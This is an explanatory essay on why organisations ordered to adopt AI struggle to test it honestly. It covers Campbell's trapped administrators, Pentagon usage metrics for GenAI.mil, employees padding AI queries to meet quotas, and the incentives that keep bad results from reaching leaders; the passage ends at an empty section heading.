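# Can institutions that are ordered to adopt AI still test it honestly?

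## What an honest test is, and who wants which result

An adoption mandate is an order from an institution's leaders that its parts use artificial intelligence (AI), usually with deadlines or targets. Armies, ministries and companies now issue such orders. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, for example, treats adoption rates as "decisive variables", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

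When a leader orders an institution to adopt an AI tool, a subordinate has to find out whether it works. That person often depends on the leader for their budget or next promotion. Reporting success is easy, but reporting that the tool slows people down or gets one answer in ten wrong means telling a superior that a public commitment was a mistake, or at least premature.

An adoption's sponsor is the leader who ordered or publicly backed it. Institutions usually test whether a tool works by running a pilot, a limited internal trial before or during wider use. A pilot is an honest test if it can come out negative, if a negative result reaches the decision-maker unaltered, and if the result can change the decision. These conditions depend much more on how the test is set up than on the tester's character, so even a scrupulous analyst can run a dishonest test if a superior has picked the participants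 or already signed the contract.

A pilot cannot come out negative if, for example, a ministry gives an AI writing assistant to forty volunteers and at the end asks them, by name, whether they found it useful. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, called this the method of "grateful testimonials" and gave ironic advice on using it. Answers are most favourable when people sign them, hand them directly to whoever runs the reform, expect to depend on that person later, and describe feelings instead of checkable facts. They are also more favourable when the respondents are a small group that volunteered or that the organisers chose. Campbell noted that even a randomised control group does not remove the effect, because the recipients know they have had the treatment.

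Other pilots produce a bad result that never reaches the minister in plain terms. Suppose the analyst finds that the assistant invents references in one draft out of eight. The analyst's superior moves the finding to an annex, and the two-page summary for the minister mentions "areas for further tuning". Nobody has falsified anything. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) describes a formal version of this process in weapons testing. At a "scoring conference", six to eight people, some representing the official in charge of the program, review the possible failures in a test and decide which ones count. Some exclusions are surely right (a power cut at the test site is little evidence about a radar). But the people making them may have interests in the result that are unrelated to the system's value.

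In one well-documented case, a trial's result could no longer change the decision it was meant to inform. In 2006 the English Department of Health began a trial of "individual budgets", which let users of social care buy their own services. Thirteen local authorities took part, and the evaluators randomly assigned people to receive a budget or to carry on as before. Less than a year in, a new minister told a conference that individual budgets would soon become national policy. *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) recounts that the local authorities then had to prepare for the roll-out while explaining to the control group why they were still withholding the budgets. Even then, the trial could still have produced a negative finding, and the evaluators could still have reported it.

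### Who gains from which result

The sponsor has the most obvious stake, since a good result would confirm their judgement and spare them embarrassment. In *Trying It Out*, a review of pilots for the British Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) found it easy to see why a minister would not want a cherished policy to fall because of research the minister had commissioned. Jowell also argued that a pilot that exposes a flawed policy should count as a success, since it may avert a larger embarrassment later. Both points apply to the same person, and which matters more probably depends on whether the sponsor expects to still be in the job when the larger embarrassment comes.

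The program manager is the official responsible for delivering a system on time and within budget. In the National Research Council's account of Pentagon purchasing, program managers earn promotion by getting their program to the next milestone, so they tend to see deficiencies as things to fix later. They also have an incentive to withhold some of what they know. A manager may do this in good faith, believing that a fault is fixable but that legislators cannot check this and might cancel a good system anyway. The Council's panel described its portraits as stylised and slightly exaggerated, and based them more on its knowledge of the process than on measurements of behaviour.

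Vendors want the sale, and a public failure loses them other sales too. An early, private failure is more useful to them because they can still repair the product. The panel conjectured that contractors would leave more problems unresolved if they faced no go/no-go decision. If so, the possibility of failing a test improves what the institution buys.

It is harder to tell which result users want. They would have to keep using a bad tool, so they have a reason to say it is bad. But they may have put effort into learning it, and they may not want to disappoint the colleague who runs the pilot. Users who fear that the tool will replace them have the opposite bias and may welcome an undeservedly bad result. Ettelt and colleagues found that local managers in the English pilots mostly wanted to change their services and win some kudos for it.

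The remaining parties are the tester and the outside overseer, such as a legislature or an audit office. Ideally the tester does not care how the test comes out, but the National Research Council's panel expected that once program staff had influence over the tester, the test would start to reflect their view of the system. Overseers lean towards wanting bad news, because the public blames Congress along with the Pentagon's leadership if a flawed program keeps its funding, while the department takes the credit if the program succeeds. But overseers are also among the least able to discover a failure for themselves. The panel ranked the parties by how much they know and how well they can interpret it, with program staff at the top, then the contractor, then the department's management. Next came the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent test office,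 which Congress created in 1983 partly because program staff had reason to conceal unfavourable data. Legislators, the news media and the public came last.

### Tests, comparisons and measures

Engineers distinguish two kinds of test that a sponsor can easily confuse. A developmental test, done by or for the developers, looks for faults and checks the product against its specification. An operational test has typical users work with the system under realistic conditions, to see whether it does its real job. A vendor's finding that a model answers 95 of 100 tax questions correctly is a developmental result. Finding out what happens when a clerk with ten minutes per case relies on those answers requires an operational test.

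The National Research Council stressed that in an operational test the "system" includes the operators, their training and their working methods. If the clerks do badly, the cause may be that nobody trained them, and the institution can act on that finding. But the sponsor can also blame almost any failure on poor training.

To know what a tool has changed, evaluators need to know what would have happened without it, which they call the counterfactual. The standard way to estimate this is with a comparison group of similar people or units who do not have the tool. Campbell's example of what goes wrong without one is a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Traffic deaths reached a record 324 in 1955, Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered severe enforcement, and deaths fell to 284 in 1956. Ribicoff announced that 40 lives had been saved. Campbell put the two figures back into a longer series and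 found that deaths had always varied from year to year, and that this fall was only slightly larger than several others. The governor had also acted because 1955 was so bad, and deaths tend to fall after a record year whatever anyone does. Campbell still thought the crackdown had done some good, but he did not think anyone could credit it with saving all 40 lives. Similarly, if an office buys an AI tool after its worst backlog ever, the backlog will probably shrink even if the tool does nothing.

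Comparison groups should be easier to arrange for software than for policing. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, points out that digital delivery lets evaluators control who gets a tool and when. It also says that few impact evaluations of AI had taken place by then.

The remaining choice is whether to count usage or outcomes. Usage metrics, such as logins, prompts and active users, measure how much people use a tool. Outcome metrics measure what the work achieved, such as time, errors, cost or mission success. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon hailed that increase in 2026. The figure is a usage metric. It means that use grew almost nineteenfold from its starting level, and it would be the same if every one of those uses had wasted the user's time.

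### Campbell's trapped administrators

Campbell, writing about the American social programs of the 1960s, asked why governments so seldom learned whether their reforms worked. To get a reform adopted, he argued, advocates present it as certain to succeed. Most reforms achieve rather little, because the problems are hard and the available means are weak. An accurate measurement will therefore probably show that the reform fell short of the promise, and everyone knows who made the promise. An administrator who understands this will permit only evaluations whose outcome he can control. Vague goals and missing comparison groups protect him because, as Campbell wrote, "there is safety under the cloak of ignorance."

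He called such people trapped administrators. They have committed themselves in advance to the reform's success, so they cannot risk learning that it failed. He contrasted them with experimental administrators, who commit only to solving the problem. They say publicly that the problem is serious, that they will try Policy A, and that they will move to Policy B if five years bring no significant improvement. A negative result for Policy A does not threaten their jobs, because their job is to keep working on the problem until they find something that works.

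In a later essay, *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, drafted around 1971, Campbell (1991) attributes this contrast to the pressures of winning approval for a reform, not to some people being cowards and others honest. Getting any new program through a bureaucracy is so difficult that its advocates are almost bound to exaggerate, and rivalry for office makes the exaggeration worse, so whoever ends up in charge of a reform has usually had to oversell it. Campbell called this the overadvocacy trap.

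Campbell supported his argument with reasoning and with what he called recurrent anecdotes of administrators trying to squelch research, so the mechanism is plausible, but we don't know how often it operates. One of the English cases also fits the argument badly. The Department of Health wanted the health service to take up telehealth, the remote monitoring of patients' symptoms, and paid for a network to encourage this. At the same time it funded a randomised trial of telehealth and related technology with over 6,000 participants, the kind of evidence Campbell expected committed sponsors to avoid. Interviews by Ettelt and colleagues suggest that officials wanted a trial strong enough to convince sceptical professionals. It seems that a committed sponsor can be willing to run a rigorous test while it is confident of a good result, and that the danger to honesty comes when the results are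 disappointing. The three English programs were among the most carefully evaluated of their time, and officials were comfortable discussing them, so these cases are unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

The wording of AI mandates alone tends to put administrators in the trapped position. An order to cut the backlog of claims by a third leaves room for a Policy B if AI doesn't work, perhaps more staff or a shorter form. An order that every unit must use AI by March specifies a solution without stating the problem, so the only fallback is a different AI tool.

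### Whether to adopt, and how

An institution may test whether to adopt AI at all, or how to adopt it: which tool, in which units, for which tasks, and with what training and checks. British evaluators similarly distinguish an impact pilot, which measures whether a policy has the intended effect, from a process pilot, which explores the best way to deliver it. A mandate may decide whether to adopt AI but leave how to adopt it wide open to testing.

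Jowell wrote that a pilot is redundant if a policy is "already cast in stone", but also that governments should pilot policies to which they have firmly committed themselves. These remarks are consistent because the first applies only when both the policy and its delivery mechanisms are fixed. Where delivery is still open, a pilot can catch harm to particular groups and faults that would cost more to repair after a full launch. Campbell went further and wanted evaluation to continue after a reform had become standard practice, in each place that adopted it, because he expected effects to vary with local conditions. Tests may in any case have most of their influence on how a policy is delivered. Jowell cites a study of American welfare officials which concluded that pilots had considerable effect on operations and less on policy itself.

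A "how" test has to meet the same conditions as any other test. The favoured tool must be able to lose to a rival, or the results must be able to show that translators gain from it while case officers do not. One possible answer to "Where should we use this?" is "nowhere", but a mandate with a quota for every unit rules that out, along with most of the local refusals that would add up to it. A series of "how" tests also cannot settle whether to adopt AI at all, the question that the mandate closed. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central guidance on evaluation, recommends quick rounds of small trials to improve a design but says that these do not replace a robust evaluation of the whole.

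None of this means the mandate is a mistake. The leader may be right that the tool will save thousands of hours, in which case the conclusion of a survey of grateful volunteers will be true. But the survey would have produced the same conclusion about a useless tool, so it isn't a good reason to believe that this one works. Honest tests can also be wrong. Some of the researchers Jowell's team interviewed described pilots that ended before the policy had time to become established and gave results that wrongly suggested it would fail. A sponsor may have a good reason to distrust a six-week trial of an unfamiliar tool.

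## How an order to adopt AI becomes a usage target

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum on 9 January. In it, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, orders senior leaders and commanders to make the department an "AI-first" force. He is unusually explicit about what officials should measure as they do so, and the memorandum therefore shows in some detail how an order to use AI becomes a target for how much people use it.

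Officials must measure and manage both cycle time and adoption rates, the "decisive variables." The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the department's AI programs, must devise metrics of deployment speed for seven flagship projects. These metrics are to be a focus of monthly reports to the deputy secretary. Every service, command and agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow the flagships, and the CDAO ranks those by speed and impact.

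Hegseth tells the CDAO to establish measures of "AI system usage and mission impact", and says that later decisions about what to fund and what to retire will depend mainly on them. The department's director of cost assessment will also review any exercise or experiment that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI, with a view to adjusting its resources. A commander who wants to test whether AI helps a headquarters plan faster needs a second headquarters that plans without it. An exercise that included both would presumably pass the review, but one run without AI, purely as a baseline, could lose funding.

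Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A three-month trial would then finish after a newer model had replaced the one it tested, and a program manager could dismiss a bad result as out of date, perhaps correctly, given how fast the models improve. In practice the department has moved more slowly. It announced a deal with OpenAI about two months after GenAI.mil launched in December 2025 (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*), but ChatGPT arrived only on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The delay shows that security testers could still hold up a product that the leadership wanted. Updates may still meet the deadline, because approving a new supplier probably takes longer than updating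 a model already in service.

Hegseth writes in the memorandum that the department must eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing as something that inhibits them. Read literally, though, the blockers to testing could be whatever slows testers down, such as a queue for a test range. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

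Other passages would suit Campbell's experimental administrator. Hegseth asks for measurable outcomes and for quick iteration "where failure accelerates learning and improvement". He wants small teams to compete under transparent metrics and asks for mission impact as well as usage. Under these instructions, an official could run an honest test by fielding two rival tools, comparing how much each helps the mission and dropping the worse one.

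Usage data arrive long before impact data. Software logs its own use from the first day, with almost no effort. To measure impact, someone has to decide what would count as an improvement to the mission, find a comparison group and wait. An official who owes the deputy secretary a monthly report and has no impact data yet will fill it with usage data. This is a prediction from the incentives, but the department's largest AI rollout so far gives some evidence for it.

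### Counting the users of GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, one of the seven flagships, is a website that gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots, at first only Google's Gemini. It opened on 9 December 2025. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that some employees suspected a cybersecurity test when the invitation popped up on their screens, until posters and an email from Hegseth showed that it was real. Hegseth wrote that he expected everyone to log in, learn the tool and work it into their routines immediately, and that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day". The instruction covered service members, civilians and contractors, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). Neither article mentions a penalty for ignoring the instruction.

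The user count rose quickly. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop in early February that the platform had had 1.1 million "unique users", and Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary who is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told an audience in June that one and a half million people were "using AI every day". Other outlets then reported 1.5 million daily users, including The Next Web in *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

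That figure is almost certainly a total of everyone who had ever used the platform. Later the same month, the CDAO (2026) said that over 1.6 million people "have used" it in its first six months. The number of prompts also suggests a running total. In May, CDO Magazine (2026) relayed an official count of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user since December. The platform already had a million users in early February. If each of them had typed one prompt every working day from then on, they alone would have produced more than 70 million by late May.

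In September another official, James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform. He said that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). By that estimate, roughly one person in six was a daily user. Mazol presented the daily figure as an impression ("I would say").

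The headline figure changed again two days after Mazol spoke. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly count larger than Mazol's count of everyone who had ever logged in. Both counts can be right only if they cover different people. Mazol may have been repeating the July total. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined the platform since then and could have brought in several hundred thousand more users.

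The starting point is just as uncertain. The Pentagon celebrated a 1,775% increase, from 80,000 users to 1.5 million. Michael dated the 80,000 to December 2025, but Mazol dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, eleven months earlier. Mazol also said the department then relied on "homebrew, bespoke models", so the 80,000 were not early users of GenAI.mil, although The Next Web described them that way. The percentage therefore compares users of older tools, at an unclear date, with everyone who had ever opened GenAI.mil. If Mazol's half a million regular users are the better comparison, use grew about sixfold, which is still fast.

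Some of the growth also came from shutting down alternatives. The CDAO used to run GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents. On 26 June it shut the application down and moved the search function to GenAI.mil as a trial version, with the full version due later in the summer. GAMECHANGER would have been the obvious tool to compare the new search with, but anyone who needed to look up a policy that week became a GenAI.mil user whether or not the new search was better.

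Much less is public about the quality of the work. As of June 2026, according to The Next Web, the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates, accuracy figures or internal assessment of the platform's output, though it may have unreleased assessments. Officials have mostly offered examples in public. Michael described a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours without AI and five with it. The CDAO writes that the platform has cut many tasks "from months to days", without saying which tasks or how anyone timed them.

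Rogelberg relays a fuller story from Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary. Glassman had asked a short-staffed team to write a congressional report with GenAI.mil, and about a week later the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. It may have been, but Glassman had suggested the tool and was senior to the people judging it, so their praise is very close to what Campbell called a grateful testimonial. The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, so it would have had enough material for a better comparison. It could have given reviewers some drafts written with the tool and some written without it, and asked them to count the errors without knowing which were which.

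### What compulsion does to a usage count

Michael didn't attribute the growth to Hegseth's order. He said people readily adopted the tool once the department made it available, because they already used such tools at home. Whether he is right matters because a user count is evidence that a tool works only to the extent that people were free not to use it.

Suppose an official thinks a new tool is as likely to work as not. The official knows from earlier software that, when staff have a free choice, 70% of them use a tool that works and 20% use one that does not. The official now asks one employee at random, who turns out to use it. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the tool works becomes

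(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 78%.

Then the institution makes use compulsory, and 95% of staff use the tool whether it works or not. The same answer from the same employee now gives

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 50%,

which is where the official started. Everything depends on the ratio between the two rates of use. Free choice makes use three and a half times as likely if the tool works, and compulsion makes it equally likely in both cases.

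A larger sample helps only if people can choose whether to use the tool. If the official asks ten people who decided independently and finds seven users, the probability that the tool works rises above 99%. Under full compulsion, the official could survey three million people and the probability would stay at 50%, so a large user count alone is not evidence that the tool works.

Few real orders are as strict as this. If half the staff use the tool because of the order and the other half choose as before, 85% will use a working tool and 60% a useless one. Finding one user then raises the official's confidence that the tool works from 50% to about 59%. GenAI.mil probably falls between a strict order and free choice. Around half the workforce had not used it by June, so people could evidently decline. The half a million regular users are probably better evidence that it works than the 1.7 million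 who had ever logged in, since an email from the secretary can get almost anybody to log in once.

Even when people choose a tool freely, their use of it shows only that they find it worth using. A chatbot that writes fluent reports with wrong figures might be very popular with the staff who have to produce those reports. Staff also copy one another, so ten users in one office may reflect a single decision. Voluntary use is therefore not especially strong evidence, weaker than the 70% and 20% suggest, and compulsion weakens it further.

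### How employees meet a target

The employees in the example at least use the tool, but under a real target some employees enter queries only to meet it. Outsiders can rarely tell how many do this, because an institution's dashboard counts queries and nobody reads the queries themselves. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, obtained the full text and time of every query at a large medical-device company in China, which they call MedTech Corp.

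On 1 March 2025, the company gave about 5,000 office and sales staff access to an AI assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target once received a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly had to pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

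Another 31.2% of employees first used the assistant in April, and 9.1% in May, bringing the share who had tried it to about 55%. But very few people went far beyond the requirement. Among employees who used it at all, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity was low in the first half of each month and climbed steeply towards the deadline. Gong and colleagues classed 31% of the queries as padding, meaning they exactly repeated an earlier query by the same person that month or had nothing to do with work.

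The true share of padding may well be higher. A language model sorted the queries by their relevance to work, and it agreed closely with human readers on a sample of 1,000. But neither could tell when an employee asked a sensible question about a product and never read the answer. The test for repetition also missed old queries with one word changed. On the other hand, some exact repeats must have been honest attempts to get a better answer.

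Branches complained that 200 queries took too long, and in July headquarters halved the target without looking at its own query logs. It announced the change in an informal memo, which some branches treated as binding and others ignored until they had further instructions. Nineteen branches switched immediately, others switched later, and fifteen were still enforcing 200 in December. Because of these differences, Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

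Employees under the lower target submitted about 29 fewer queries a month, a 30% drop, and about 90% of that drop was padding. The number of distinct, work-related queries barely changed, so the second hundred queries had given the company almost nothing except a higher count. A manager who saw only the dashboard would have concluded that adoption had fallen by nearly a third.

Monthly sales also rose by 7% in a group of over 500 sales employees, the only staff whose individual output the researchers could see. This result needs more caution because local personnel offices chose when to switch, and branches that relaxed the rule early may differ in other ways, although sales in the two sets of branches had followed similar trends beforehand. Typing 29 queries also takes perhaps an hour a month, which seems too little to explain 7% more sales, though people who had been filling the whole quota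 would have saved more time than the average. The evidence on padding does not depend on the sales result.

Nobody has published comparable data from the American technology companies, where the practice became known as "tokenmaxxing", or running up one's own token count to look productive. Tokens are the fragments of text, about three quarters of a word each, that a language model reads and writes. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked some 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they used. Their total passed 60 trillion in 30 days, according to Fortune (2026), or about 700 million per person. An Amazon employee described "so much pressure" to use the company's tools. These accounts establish that the incentive existed and that staff noticed it, but not how much of the use was waste. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer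 spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result.

### Why companies dropped their targets

Both companies have since backed away. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had closed its own leaderboard by June 2026. In October, Amazon issued guidelines telling engineers that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Meta told its engineers in September that it would not judge their impact by token counts or adoption dashboards. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of reporting by The Information and WIRED, adds that the new review criteria no longer mention "usage of AI". Meta calls this a clarification and says it always judged people by their contributions, which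 some employees dispute.

Under Meta's revised wording, the results it wants from employees "can be supported by AI or other means". This is nearly the commitment Campbell recommended, since it fixes the goal and leaves the method open. An engineer who finds that a tool slows the work down can now stop using it and still meet the criteria. Amazon has not gone as far. Its guidelines state with certainty that AI will be at the centre of software engineering, whatever the best practices turn out to be, so the company has reopened the question of how to use AI but not whether to use it.

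Amazon's October guidelines also still support AI metrics while admitting their flaws, according to Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. The Miami Herald reports a shift towards "normalized deployments", a count of code that ships. This count is closer to an outcome than tokens are, but shipped code can still be useless, and engineers may learn to ship it in smaller pieces. Other employers are still adding AI to their reviews. The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its staff on AI but gives no credit for time saved, according to Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*.

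The bill seems to have changed many managers' minds. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), the consultant Jue Wang says that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. In her example, $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers comes to $4 million a month that no manager had planned for. Constantin reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T have all capped employees' use. An invoice has an advantage over an internal evaluation because it arrives whether or not anyone wants it, comes from a party with no reason to soften the number, and doesn't require a subordinate to risk their career by presenting it.

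But an invoice shows only what a tool costs, so a company that relies on it alone may cut a valuable use along with a worthless one. The signal also disappears when the price is low or somebody else pays. The Pentagon may be approaching a similar limit, set by computing capacity. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told the September conference at which Mazol spoke that the department doesn't have enough of it to put AI into everything and needs to be "more deliberate" about whether its models are fit for purpose.

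### The case for ordering people to use AI

These problems don't show that leaders should leave adoption to individual choice. When use was voluntary at MedTech Corp, 85% of the staff had never opened the AI assistant. Gong and colleagues give the example of a salesperson who could prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes with the assistant and 40 to 60 minutes without it. That may be optimistic, but people who have never tried a tool cannot know whether it would help them. Gong and colleagues list several reasons why employees might avoid a useful tool: learning takes effort, old routines are comfortable, and employees who show what AI can do may worry that they have made their own jobs look unnecessary. An order overcomes at least the first two.

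An order also gives people permission to use AI. Michael attributed the low use of AI at the Pentagon before GenAI.mil to unclear rules and to staff not knowing where to find the tools. The employees who mistook the launch invitation for a security test were sensibly cautious, and the secretary's email reassured them as much as it required them to use AI. Access and permission might have achieved much of the same effect without an expectation of daily use, but a leader who wants fast results has reason not to wait to find out.

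Early results can mislead, too. Clerks work more slowly while they learn a new system, and an office may have to rearrange its procedures before the tool saves any time. If output dips before it rises, a voluntary trial may collapse because people go back to what they know, whereas an order can keep them using the tool. This argument for a mandate is reasonable, but it can also excuse any failure, since a sponsor can always say that the gains are still to come. The argument is much stronger if the sponsor states beforehand how long the dip should last and what the institution will do if output has not recovered by then.

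A mandate tests a tool on people whom a voluntary pilot misses. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and a tool that works for them may do little for their colleagues. If a whole branch has to use the assistant, its results include reluctant and badly trained people, who will be among the users anyway once the tool is everywhere. A mandate that starts in some branches before others can therefore give a fairer measure of outcomes than any group of volunteers, even though it makes the usage count useless. MedTech Corp imposed its 200-query rule on every branch at once, so Gong and colleagues could only describe what followed. They could estimate the effect of halving the requirement, though, because the memo announcing the change had confused half the branches.

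## Why staff do not report bad results to superiors

A Pentagon program manager whose promotion depends on reaching the next milestone has a reason to avoid operational tests, which can only delay a program that is on schedule. According to a National Research Council panel, managers give testing little money and save most of the budget for development. The panel suspected that the most troubled programs had the smallest test budgets because fixing their designs had used up the money.

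Putting off repairs was especially tempting with software, because people often wrongly thought it was easier to fix than hardware. Decision-makers would approve a system expecting programmers to correct its errors during production. This caused problems because software failures were often very serious.

### What a manager gains by keeping quiet

Suppose a manager learns that a system has failed a test and cares only about their own career. Let C be what the manager loses by reporting the failure now, such as a promotion or the goodwill of a superior. Let p be the chance that someone later finds out that the manager knew, and L the penalty if they do. The manager reports the failure only if

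C < p × L.

If the penalty for concealment is twice the cost of reporting, the manager will report only when the chance of discovery is above 50%.

The chance that a hidden fault comes to light during a manager's tenure depends on how long the manager stays. Suppose the chance is 15% each year. Over ten years it adds up to about 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰), and a manager who stays that long does better to report the fault. Over two years it is only about 28% (1 − 0.85²), and a manager who then moves on does better to say nothing. A penalty can follow someone to their next post, but investigators would then have to establish who knew what, and when, in an office where most of the staff may have changed.

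One advantage of short postings is that some bad news probably comes out in a new manager's first few months, when C is low because the manager can blame inherited faults on the predecessor. After that, the faults start to look like the new manager's own.

It is hard to say whether the failures of AI tools are more or less likely to be discovered than those of other equipment. A missile may sit in storage for years before anyone learns that it doesn't work, whereas a clerk may notice within days that an AI tool has invented a reference. But no single clerk can see that a tool saves the office no time overall. By the time anyone measures that, the vendor may have replaced the model, making it hard to prove that the old one failed.

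The rule leaves out conscience, which surely matters to many people. It also treats C as known, but managers may overestimate it. The panel could name only four major weapon systems that the Pentagon had cancelled over twelve years largely because they failed operational tests, and those cases were disputed. A system that failed normally went back for repairs and another test. But a year of repairs may be enough to discourage a manager with a milestone to meet from reporting a failure.

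### Four layers of management

A bad result usually has to get past several people. Suppose there are four layers between the analyst who ran a pilot and the minister, and each passes on 70% of the bad news it receives. The minister then hears about 24% of it (0.7⁴). If each layer passed on 90%, the minister would hear 66%. For the minister to hear 80%, each layer would have to pass on almost 95%.

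The minister's own position is worse than these figures suggest. Suppose half of all pilots fail and the minister hears of no problem with a particular one. Among such pilots, the share that failed is

(0.5 × 0.76) / (0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.38 / 0.88 ≈ 43%.

A minister who hears no bad results and assumes success will be wrong in more than four cases out of ten, even though most people in the reporting chain pass on most of what they hear.

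The 24% figure assumes that each of the four layers decides independently. If the same circumstances lead either all four to pass the finding on or all four to withhold it, it arrives 70% of the time. However, the example also assumes that a finding either arrives intact or doesn't arrive, and a real one can be weakened on the way up. "Case officers took 20% longer" may become "effects on speed were mixed" and then "some staff are still adapting".

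Bad news can also reach senior officials and go no further. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, whose launch failed in October 2013. An outside consulting firm reportedly gave a clear warning in late March of that year, and some senior White House officials received a briefing on it in April. According to some lawmakers, Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track.

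### Paying people to agree

Honest reporting can hurt staff even when their superior sincerely wants the truth. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains why. A superior wants an analyst to investigate carefully, but cannot observe the effort directly and often has no correct answer to check the report against. The superior does have their own impression, and two people who have looked carefully at the same thing should usually agree, so it seems sensible to reward the analyst when the report matches that impression.

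Rewarding analysts for reports that match their superior's impression encourages honesty as long as they don't know what that impression is. Suppose a tool is as likely to work as not, the analyst's test gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the superior's impression is right 75% of the time. If the test shows that the tool fails, an honest report will match the superior's impression with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%, and a false one only 30% of the time, so an honest report is more likely to be rewarded. But if the superior has already said that the tool works, and will judge the report against that opinion, only a false report will earn the reward.

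The sponsor of an adoption mandate has announced an opinion to the whole institution before anyone runs a test, so even the most junior analyst knows which result would support that opinion.

Prendergast expected the desire to conform to make decisions more centralised. He also concluded that a firm may do better to replace incentive pay with a flat salary, which gives the analyst less reason to work hard but no reason to conform. In reply, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) proved in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that, in principle, an optimally designed contract secures both effort and honesty. Their result is probably less help to a ministry, where an analyst's prospects depend on annual appraisals and a superior's general opinion, which nobody designs to reward honesty.

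### Why silence doesn't give a failure away

Hiding a bad result may not work if superiors know that the test took place. A leader who knows that five units ran pilots, but has reports from only four, can easily guess why the fifth has not reported. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both developed this argument in 1981. In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. A buyer who can tell that something is being withheld should assume the worst, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

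Suppose the five units have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The unit with a 5 reports its score. The leader now expects a silent unit to have the average of the remaining scores, 2.5, so the unit with a 4 reports too. The average among the silent units drops to 2, so the unit with a 3 reports. The unit with a 2 then reports because the leader would otherwise expect its score to be 1.5. Only the unit with a 1 has nothing to gain by reporting, and by then the leader can infer its score from its silence.

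The argument breaks down if the leader doesn't know who ran a test. Suppose each unit had only an even chance of running a pilot, and the leader cannot tell which ones did. A unit that ran none would have scored 3 on average. Units with a 3, 4 or 5 still report, but those with a 1 or a 2 can now hide among the units that have nothing to report. The leader's best estimate for a silent unit is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7 ≈ 2.6,

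where 0.2 is the chance that a unit ran a pilot and scored 1 or 2. Both of these units look better silent than they would if they reported. An institution that keeps no list of its pilots therefore protects the worst of them, even from a leader who reasons perfectly.

Real leaders probably trust silence more than they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players who had to interpret the silence were not suspicious enough of it unless they got repeated feedback. A minister may never get that feedback, because it would require learning the results that units had not reported.

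The disclosure argument also depends on a leader who wants to know. A sponsor who has publicly promised success may prefer to treat silence as good news, and a unit then faces no penalty for staying silent. Keil, Smith and colleagues describe cases in which staff reported serious problems to people who had the power to stop a project but continued it. An employee on one of three failed Canadian projects said that many managers would not accept how bad things were because the project was so high-level that there was great pressure to continue. Staff who see a colleague's warning disregarded have less reason to speak up.

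### Evidence from software projects

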